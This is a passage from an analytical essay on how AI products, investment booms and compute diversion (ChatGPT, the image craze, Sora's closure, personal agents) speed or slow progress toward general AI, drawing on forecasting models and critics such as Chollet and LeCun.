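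Christiano also argued that holding back a product delays AI progress less than it seems to. People would underestimate AI for longer, then invest faster once they discovered how far it had come, and this would cancel most of the delay. He later guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

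Capital spending on AI is near $1 trillion a year by 2026, so $10 billion looks far too low as a measure of the boom. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. If they had grown at their later pace of about 70% a year, they would have ended the year less than half as high. If research inputs jumped by the same proportion and stayed on the higher path, the formula gives a shift in the date of about seven months, assuming inputs grow fourfold a year.

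That calculation attributes the whole jump to ChatGPT and assumes that nothing would have replaced it. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, the date moved by at most fifteen weeks, because even a complete halt in research between the two releases would have caused no longer a delay. The later figures therefore support Habryka on the amount of money but do little to settle whether ChatGPT was replaceable. Rival chatbots soon appeared, but Google hurried its own out in response to ChatGPT, so its release date is poor evidence of what Google would have done otherwise.

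### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied a change in the growth rate itself. They measured progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons from mostly software tasks. GPT-4's horizon at 50% success is about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method.

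Their model has two equations. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the quality of algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on training compute. Then

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

In the first equation, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality. The second equation is a standard economic model of how new ideas arise. In it, more experiments produce more improvement, but because β is positive, each further percentage gain is harder than the last.

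Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithmic quality is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, because E^λ and A^β then grow equally fast. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that compute has been growing so quickly that algorithmic quality gets close to this growth rate within months.

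Now let ε be the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = ε(1 + λ/β)g

Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, so each doubling of compute goes with roughly 0.9 doublings of time horizon. In this model, a one-time increase in compute still saves ln(1 + x)/g years once algorithms have caught up, because it raises their quality by as much as the same increase from normal growth would have.

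To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same algorithms throughout its family, so differences in time horizon should come mostly from compute. If ε is constant, a graph with logarithmic scales should show straight lines with the same slope for both families. After allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. That rose to 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each developer had divided compute between model size and training data.

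The test covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is modest evidence. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements on Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The gains also levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that in their forecast, the delays became longer, because each further gain then required more compute than the last.

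The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that the growth rate between 2029 and 2030 continues afterwards. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

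Their forecast assumes that experimental compute is the only thing limiting better algorithms, which rules out a rapid acceleration from AI systems doing the research. Adding human researchers makes little difference in their model. With their estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizon by about 45%, even if hiring continued as before. But algorithms may depend less on compute than the model assumes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a split that attributes 46% of the growth in time horizon to algorithms and the rest to compute. On that split, if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizon by only 27%.

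Recent data fit the model imperfectly. *Efficiency vs Capability* reports that, on METR's updated tasks, the frontier time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (about 3.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days since 2023 (nearly sevenfold). OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, close to the older trend in training compute. Growth in time horizon therefore seems to have sped up without a matching acceleration in compute. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's total includes serving compute and the share going to research may have changed.

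In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, says he thinks progress sped up because companies began to use much more reinforcement learning in 2024. He thinks they cannot keep increasing it so fast once it takes up most of their training compute. If he is right, progress should fall back towards the older trend. He also warns that METR's measurements are imperfect. The people whose times METR used for longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and a model that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon because of how METR fits its curve.

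The date of 2029 for month-long tasks already looks late. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to longer tasks, counts a working month as 167 hours and leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, following its source's fitting rule. A system with a 16-hour horizon in October 2026 would reach 167 hours around the end of 2027 at the recent pace, or in August 2028 at the slower one. The projected slowdown in compute starts only around 2028, so a system could pass the month-long milestone before slower spending has much effect. The predicted delay could still occur, but it would then fall mainly on harder milestones.

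### Models in which useful AI attracts investment

Whitfill and colleagues take the path of spending as given, while other forecasters assume that early AI can raise it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate 100%. In his model, AI's ability depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a feedback loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which increases its economic impact and attracts investment that pays for even better AI. Automation also speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper.

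Davidson calls the moment when investors take notice the "wake-up". In the model, it comes when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and investment grows faster from then on. Narrow systems can help reach that threshold, since general AI in this framework may be one system or many working together.

The effect of an earlier wake-up follows from the arithmetic of growth rates. Let inputs grow at rate g₁ before the wake-up and at a faster rate g₂ afterwards. A product that brings the wake-up forward by d years then produces

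time shift = d(1 − g₁/g₂)

If inputs double every year before the wake-up and quadruple every year afterwards, a product that brings the wake-up forward by a year brings general AI forward by six months. If inputs already triple every year beforehand, the gain is only about two and a half months. For the fifteen weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4, the shifts would be about seven weeks and three weeks. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates are therefore closer than they look, because someone could move from one to the other by modestly changing their view of how much the boom accelerated research, or by assuming that a replacement product would have taken a few months longer.

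The events of 2022 and 2023 do not match Davidson's trigger very well. Investors rushed in because a free chatbot led them to expect that AI would soon do valuable work, but the chatbot probably could not yet automate 6% of all cognitive tasks. A real wake-up depends on what people expect as well as on what AI can do, so a striking demonstration has more influence than its economic value would justify.

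*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of AI and the wider economy. In the model, investment goes into chips and into research on hardware and software, which together raise effective compute. Some of that compute trains better models, and some runs "digital workers" that do the tasks AI can automate. Their work raises economic output, part of which pays for more AI.

In the basic version, an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to give a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Because the planner knows how AI will develop, it starts investing long before AI is useful, and no product can surprise it into a rush of investment like the one after ChatGPT. An early product affects the date only through the output it adds.

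An optional part of GATE drops the assumption of perfect foresight. Investors start out unsure how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do. A good product could then increase investment by reducing their doubts, and a disappointing one could discourage them. Another option makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to everyone else, so it invests too little. GATE also includes limits that the simple formula leaves out. Building data centres quickly costs more than building them slowly, and Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* adds that research on hardware and software has diminishing returns. A sudden increase in funding therefore buys less progress than the same money spread over several years.

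The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, takes a third approach and enters future compute as a fixed series of numbers. Its December 2025 model put the median date for a "superhuman coder", a system that would far outperform a lab's whole programming staff, about five years later than the group's previous model. Slower projected growth in the leading lab's compute and staff accounted for about one of those years. Another came from treating experimental compute as a separate requirement for better software, whereas the older model counted only labour. The group got these figures by changing its assumptions, so they measure how sensitive the forecast is to spending, but not how spending responds to products.

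The group's latest version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), includes revenue as a sign of how capable AI is. The forecasters predict when labs will have an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In one of their three methods, they estimate how much revenue the leading developer would earn by the time it has one, then use past sales to work out how capable its models would have to be to earn that much. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue to grow more slowly, by five to seven times a year, because they doubt that sales can keep up the recent pace.

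In the forecasting model, none of that revenue pays for compute, so a hit product would not speed up research unless the forecasters also raised their compute figures, which they had not updated since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, wrote that he had come to expect more capital spending than those figures implied. The method could also lead them to mistake marketing for technical progress. If a company doubled its sales by advertising an unchanged AI model, they would have to conclude that the Automated Coder was closer.

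Kokotajlo treats AI revenue as evidence of how soon general AI will arrive. In December 2025 he wrote that he would expect it sooner if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it only doubled. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. By April 2026, his median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

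### What experts said about funding

Before the boom, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 experts who had attended a 2009 conference on general AI for *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). They asked when AI would reach milestones such as passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and whether massive extra funding would change the dates. Most of the experts doubted that it would, especially if a few approaches received most of the money.

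Research inputs were growing far more slowly in 2009 than they are now, so under the formula a large funding increase would have moved the date by many years. The experts evidently did not think money was the main constraint. Many wanted to combine several techniques into one design but disagreed about how, and a larger budget could have paid for the wrong design. Their scepticism is notable because people in a poorly funded field had an incentive to say that funding would help. But 21 conference attendees are a small and unusual group, and they answered before labs had learned to improve general models by buying more compute.

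In 2023, AI Impacts questioned far more researchers about the causes of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, describes the survey, whose 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked some of them to imagine that the previous decade had seen half as much of one input, and to estimate how much less AI would have advanced. The inputs were researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. AI Impacts had asked a similar question in its 2016 survey.

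On average, the 2023 respondents thought AI progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much. This fits the fact that halving funding throughout the decade lowers its level but not its growth rate. If inputs were quadrupling each year, the halving would delay progress by only half a year, but when computing costs fall more slowly, the delay grows every year.

By the same reasoning, slower progress in algorithms should be very damaging, yet respondents put it among the least damaging changes, along with halving researchers' effort. They may have thought cheap computing would have compensated for weaker algorithms. They may also have found the question hard to answer, since better algorithms are both part of the progress they had to estimate and one of its causes.

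## Computing power and staff taken from research to serve customers

A popular product can slow a lab's research for some months, even if it speeds that research up later. New customers can arrive within days, but the lab can take a year or more to turn the product's revenue into working chips, because labs order capacity that far ahead. Until the new chips are running, the lab has to serve those customers with the chips and engineers it already has, and its researchers want the same chips.

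### How customers compete with experiments

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and splits them evenly between research and customers. If customer use rises by 40% in a week, serving them takes another 20,000 chips. The lab can cap what each customer uses, turn new customers away, raise prices, answer some requests with a smaller model, or rent chips at short notice for a high price. If it does none of these, the 20,000 chips have to come from research, which loses 40% of its compute.

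A surge in customer use takes a larger share of research compute at a lab that has little of it. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* records Lin Junyang, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, saying at a Beijing summit in January 2026 that serving customers already took the vast majority of his team's compute. He thought OpenAI and other American labs put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. If "vast majority" means 80%, a 10% rise in use would take 40% of the research compute. At a lab that spends 27% of its compute on customers, roughly Anthropic's position in early 2026, the same rise would take less than 4%.

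The number of engineers is also fixed in the short run. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, even its login system could not handle the number of users. OpenAI's researchers had more efficient code for running models, so a group of staff rushed to move it into the product, as Greg Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Teams within OpenAI have competed for compute for years. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman calls the discussions about compute the company's most intense internal conversations. Managers reassess the compute budget every quarter, and even a public promise may not protect a team's share. OpenAI had committed 20% of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's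 work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that much. The compute may have gone to other researchers rather than to serving customers. Still, if safety researchers lose compute, that may affect how well developers can control general AI more than when it arrives.

### The image craze of spring 2025

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users make pictures with GPT-4o, one of its general models. Within days, people were filling social media with photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio. At one point, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the company's AI chips, and announced temporary limits on image requests (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*).

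The limits were not enough. Altman later told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also borrowed compute from its researchers and slowed the release of other features, as Okemwa reports in *OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things*. He said the company did not have hundreds of thousands of spare chips. At the end of the year, Brockman said in a video that OpenAI had moved "a bunch of compute" from research to meet the demand, and called this "sacrificing the future for the present".

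Neither man said how many chips OpenAI moved or for how long. Both had a reason to stress the shortage, since OpenAI was trying to justify enormous spending on data centres. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* suggested that Brockman was making excuses for falling behind Google. But the two accounts agree, and this is the clearest known case of a lab taking chips from research to serve customers.

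### Pressure from rivals

Competition for customers can also change how researchers use the compute they keep. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used far more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this partly to market pressure.

Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast amount of text, and in post-training, developers improve its reasoning and answers. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with only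 $20 million of pre-training.

This explains how OpenAI could build a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, that would have taken more experiments, more specially prepared data and more time. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were better than its own at writing software, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered.

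OpenAI's spending on research compute, including training, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so it was not cutting research overall. Epoch AI therefore expected the large training runs to return with GPT-6. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 chips. That fits the forecast, although total compute also depends on how long the run lasted.

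In December 2025 OpenAI was under pressure from Google, whose Gemini 3 had outperformed OpenAI's models on independent tests. Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Most of the work he postponed was on other products. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Fortune (2025) describes advertising as a major source of revenue that OpenAI had been counting on.

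The code red is weak evidence that products take staff from general research, because it moved people from several products to one, and improving that product partly meant improving the general model behind it. Altman told staff in the same memo that a new reasoning model would arrive the following week.

Stronger evidence came in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that, according to ten current and former employees, OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing "credits", and those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The Irish Times also published the article, under the title *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

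Three senior people left over the change. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who led work on reasoning models, left in January after seven years. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned, and people close to him said that OpenAI's leaders had refused him more computing power and staff. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

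Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that staff had started themselves. Both sides could be right, because a company can spend most of its compute on research and still turn down many researchers' requests for it. But Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's research used about half its compute in 2025. Unless that share had since risen, Chen's claim holds only if he counted nearly all research as long-term and foundational, including work on the next version of ChatGPT's model.

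The dispute over Tworek's project was also partly scientific. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. If Pachocki was right, refusing Tworek the chips brought general AI closer. The employees' account is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT influenced which research OpenAI supported, but it does not show that the company's progress towards general AI slowed.

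### The closure of Sora

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was narrower than ChatGPT because people used it only to make videos. On March 24, 2026, six months after launching a standalone Sora app, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The decision ended a partnership in which Disney was to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age that the company was focusing its work as demand for compute grew, and that the Sora team would continue research on simulating the world for robots.

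OpenAI had reportedly already diverted Sora's chips to a new general model, code-named Spud, which powers coding and business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the Sora team had proposed training another video model for use inside ChatGPT, but the company balked at the cost. By the time OpenAI gave up Sora, it had fallen to 19th in a ranking of video generators.

Brockman explained the choice to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI had ranked the possible uses of its models, and the top two were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for people. It did not expect to have enough compute even for those. Sora's models also worked quite differently from the GPT series, so improving one did little for the other. OpenAI kept image generation, which was just as much entertainment, because its GPT models could do it.

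Scarce compute can therefore hurt narrow products more than general research. A video generator that needs its own models uses chips that could run or train a general model, which serves many kinds of customer. OpenAI gave Sora some of these chips for a while, but shut Sora down fairly quickly once it had a more valuable use for them.

### Personal agents in autumn 2026

A chatbot uses compute mainly when someone asks it a question. A personal agent can keep working between conversations, and a single request may lead it to read documents, run a program, check the result and start again. FrenchWeb's *Derrière les Dots, OPEN AI recadre ses prix* points out that each subscriber therefore uses more compute even as individual tasks get cheaper, because people ask for more ambitious work.

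OpenAI was short of capacity even before it released its agents. In November 2023 it paused sign-ups for its $20 plan, as Osmonbekov (2026) recalls in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. On September 10, 2026, it stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month plan because of high demand for Astra, which can operate a computer much as a person does.

On September 29 OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents each with its own cloud computer. It also added a $500 plan and halved new $200 subscribers' allowance for coding and office work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier*. In *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, Albergotti (2026) found the prices more revealing than the agents.

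SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, had the same problem with its agent, Grok Bot. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agent reached 800,000 paying weekly users within about three months. Subscribers then began running out of their weekly allowance days early. One reported that his recorded use had jumped from 44% to 87% in 24 minutes, although a faulty usage display caused some of the alarming readings. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* reports that Musk responded to complaints by saying the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and that Grok's official account confirmed the company had adjusted allowances because of it.

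Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, asked whether the push for personal agents might fail for lack of compute. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had told reporters that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, were "on the compute heavy side". They were then available only to people paying at least $100 a month. OpenAI had just begun sending some of the agents' tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and Fry expected costs to fall quickly. A month later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, OpenAI began offering a Dot to subscribers on its $20 plan at no extra charge, but still capped the work an agent could start.

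In these cases the companies openly rationed service to customers, and there is no public evidence that they took chips from research as OpenAI had in 2025. Agents can still reduce research by leaving less money for it. OpenAI told investors that its spending on computing power to serve customers had quadrupled in 2025, before Dots existed. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, reportedly fell from 40% to 33%. At 33%, $10 billion of sales leaves $3.3 billion for research and everything else, down from $4 billion at 40%.

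### How long a delay?

In 2025, someone who worked in image generation argued on the forum LessWrong that the craze for AI-generated images was good news for anyone who wanted general AI to arrive later. The writer estimated that each image kept a chip busy for between ten seconds and two minutes, so a company that received one request a second would need 10 to 120 chips to keep its queue from growing. To serve millions of users, OpenAI must have taken chips from the machines it used to train models.

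The writer also expected a lasting change of priorities. Image models needed their own training and staff, and images seemed a better business than text, which in the writer's experience barely made money. Because Altman was interested in products, OpenAI might keep moving people and chips to images, and other companies might follow. The writer now expected general AI to arrive a few years later than previously forecast. Anthropic, which had no image generator, seemed likely to take the lead.

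A reader agreed that OpenAI might slow down but thought the delay would be at most a year, because the company was already building data centres. A delay could change which company reached general AI first without changing when the industry got there, since rivals had lost no chips. Anthropic might feel less pressure to release products, but its internal research would continue.

Altman and Brockman later confirmed that OpenAI had taken chips from research, though the number may have been modest. If a million new users each made one picture in the same hour, OpenAI would have needed between about 2,800 and 33,000 chips, based on the writer's estimate of the time per image. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI probably had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the start of 2025, so these pictures would have taken between about 1% and 8% of its compute. Existing users were making pictures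 too, so the real share could have been several times higher.

The prediction about priorities was less accurate. Text and code became excellent businesses, and OpenAI later shut down its video generator to focus on its GPT models. The prediction that Anthropic would take the lead was correct.

If OpenAI lost 20% of its research compute for three months, and its progress was proportional to that compute, it would lose about 18 days of progress. The true delay would probably be shorter, since researchers can postpone their least promising experiments first, and some of their work needs little compute. If research compute grows fourfold in a year, the lab could then catch up on the missed experiments in less than five days.

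The delay to the whole field would be shorter still. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the combined computing power of the five best-equipped developers. If each contributed to progress in proportion to its computing power, an 18-day delay at OpenAI would delay the field by about five days. The field's delay would be longer if OpenAI were well ahead and the others depended on its discoveries.

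A lasting loss of compute matters more. The formula for extra funding also works in reverse, and gives these delays for a single lab:

| Loss of research compute | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for three months | at most 18 days | at most 18 days |
| 20% permanently | 59 days | 118 days |
| 50% permanently | 6 months | 1 year |

Research seems to have lost part of its share of OpenAI's compute spending, though its research compute grew substantially. In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly three quarters of its compute budget on research. If serving costs then quadrupled while research spending rose to $9 billion, research's share fell to a little over half. If research had kept its 2024 share of the same total, OpenAI would have had about a third more research compute, which would put it about two and a half months ahead if that compute grows fourfold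 a year. But without the customers it was serving, OpenAI would have had less revenue and less appeal to investors, so the total would almost certainly have been smaller.

Losing people could do more lasting damage than a few months without chips. A company can replace the chips taken from research when its next data centre opens, but a researcher who leaves takes years of experience of what has failed. The field usually keeps that experience if the researcher keeps working elsewhere, so the loss again falls mostly on one company. The whole field loses if the researcher gives up a promising line of work or spends a long time raising money to continue it.

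The largest effect of serving customers on research may be the loss of managers' attention, which is also the hardest to measure. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether ChatGPT's success with consumers had distracted OpenAI, used up its chips and made it late to sell AI for work. Brockman agreed there was "some truth" in the claim that OpenAI had been late to agents. He also said that people who use a chatbot like a search engine may not benefit much from a more intelligent model, so serving them gives a lab less reason to build one. But he saw ChatGPT's billion users as an investment, because OpenAI could introduce them to agents later.

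### From scarcity to new data centres

Shortages also gave OpenAI a reason to build more data centres. Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre programme, dates from January 2025, two months before the image craze, but Altman used the craze to argue for more capacity, saying that with more chips OpenAI would not have needed such drastic limits. Later agreements covered at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of custom chips developed with Broadcom, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2026. Together these are nearly 14 times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

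In March 2026 Altman handed oversight of safety and security to other executives so he could focus on raising capital and securing computing resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion that year, much of it for infrastructure, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

Customers may take much of the new capacity. Brockman estimated in June 2026 that only 10 million to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. He did not expect the world ever to have enough compute for everything people would want. Local opposition to data centres could also delay construction. OpenAI has started calling data centres "compute campuses" and has promised to reduce the strain on nearby power grids.

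However, researchers would need only a small part of the new capacity to make up for a temporary loss. At fourfold growth, a lab that gives up a fifth of its research compute for three months delays general AI by 18 days, and a lasting increase of about 7% in research compute makes up for that delay. If a shortage leads a company to build at least that much more research compute than it otherwise would have, the surge of customers brings general AI closer overall, despite slowing research at first.

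## Whether successful products narrow the research that is tried

More research compute brings general AI closer only if researchers use it on methods that can produce general AI. Some critics of commercial AI believe that successful products keep researchers working on the wrong methods. A method that makes money attracts engineers, investors and prestige, while people with other ideas struggle to find funding, chips and students. If the profitable method cannot produce general AI, the field will have to go back to the ideas it neglected, and general AI will arrive later than it would have without those products.

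The argument that successful products delay general AI rests on two premises. The first is that a product's success reduces the amount of work on other methods, not just their share of a growing field. The second is that the profitable method will never reach generality, and that little of the work on it will help whichever method does. There would also be a delay if the profitable method did reach generality, but later than some neglected method would have.

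Earlier critics objected that successful narrow systems limited the research being tried. Since ChatGPT, most critics have objected to language models instead. These models are already general, but the critics think another kind of general model would go further.

### Expert systems and the "Narrow AI Trap"

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked in AI since the 1960s, described the field's turn to applications in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). AI's founders had wanted programs with people's general ability to solve problems, but later researchers built "performance programs", which did well in one specialised area. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nilsson proposed judging progress by how many paid human jobs machines could do. He urged researchers to build general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate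 system for each job.

Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit* compares AI to climbing an unconquered peak, with detours along the way. He did not think applied work was wasted, because he expected general programs to use specialised ones as tools.

The biggest commercial detour was the expert-system boom of the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based program called XCON to configure customers' computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook puts the AI industry at a few million dollars in 1980 and billions by 1988. The collapse began in 1987, when cheaper ordinary computers destroyed the market for machines built specially to run AI programs, which had been worth roughly half a billion dollars a year. Companies also found their expert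 systems expensive to maintain, and many of the firms that sold them closed.

Expert systems fit the dead-end premise well, because nobody has built a general system out of rules collected from specialists, but they fit the crowding-out premise less well. In 1986, at the height of the expert-systems boom, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, which is still the method developers use to train neural networks. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point out that researchers had many of the key ideas of deep learning by the 1980s but could not apply them at scale until the 2010s, when they had suitable hardware, software and data. More funding for neural networks in 1986 could not have supplied that hardware. The collapse of expert systems may have done more harm than the boom,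 because it made funders wary of anything called AI.

In 2002 Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book title, to distinguish their goal from the narrow work that occupied most of the field. Goertzel has long complained that funders prefer narrow AI because it promises results soon, and leave very little for general research. Voss and Mlađan Jovanović developed this complaint in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), where they blame incentives. Academics need publications, companies need impressive demonstrations to raise money, and both prefer benchmarks they already know how to improve on. An early general system would do badly on those benchmarks, so its makers would appear to be failing.

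Even a well-funded team that wants to build general AI can fall into what has been called the "Narrow AI Trap". Under pressure to show progress, its engineers work out how to solve a test problem themselves and build their solution into the program. The program's score rises, but it is no better at working out solutions to new problems.

Voss has a commercial interest in this argument. He founded Aigo, a company that sells conversational AI, and *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), also by Voss and Jovanović, presents Aigo's design as a more direct path to general AI. The design is a cognitive architecture, meaning that it tries to include all the essential parts of a mind from the start. Voss and Jovanović concede that earlier cognitive architectures were inefficient, were too modular and lacked a deep theory of learning, so investors may have passed them over because they did not work well.

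### Chollet and LeCun on language models

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, was working at Google when he said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by "probably like 5-10 years". In the interview, which Patel published as *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said OpenAI had caused leading labs to stop publishing their research and had set off enthusiasm for language models that absorbed resources other ideas could have used. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to general AI. In his view, the field had progressed faster in 2015 and 2016, with perhaps a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions.

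Chollet gave no calculation for his estimate, but the earlier formula for a lasting loss of resources shows how large a loss it requires. If the resources for a neglected approach would otherwise have doubled every year, a five-year delay requires cutting them to 1/32 of what they would have been, and a ten-year delay to less than 1/1,000. If they would have grown by only 20% a year, cuts of 60% and 84% would cause the same delays. His figure is therefore more plausible for an approach that few people were going to fund anyway.

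A ten-year setback is also hard to reconcile with his later forecasts. By August 2025 he had shortened his forecast for general AI from about ten years to about five, after seeing models adapt to tasks that were new to them. In the spring of 2026 he still expected it around 2030 or soon after. If it arrives in 2030, a ten-year setback would mean it would otherwise have arrived in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Even a complete halt in useful research from ChatGPT's launch until 2030 would delay general AI by only about seven years.

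Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a similar case. He joined Meta in 2013 and was its chief AI scientist when he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. Meta's new lab was concentrating on language models, which LeCun considered useful but a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. He wanted to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict how a situation will change. In January 2025 he had predicted that something better would replace the language-model approach within three to five years.

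LeCun restated his case with co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that shared tools and benchmarks have drawn researchers to one design, and that this slows progress by narrowing the search. They also reject general AI as a goal and favour systems that adapt quickly to specialised work, so LeCun is now calling for a different goal as well as a different approach.

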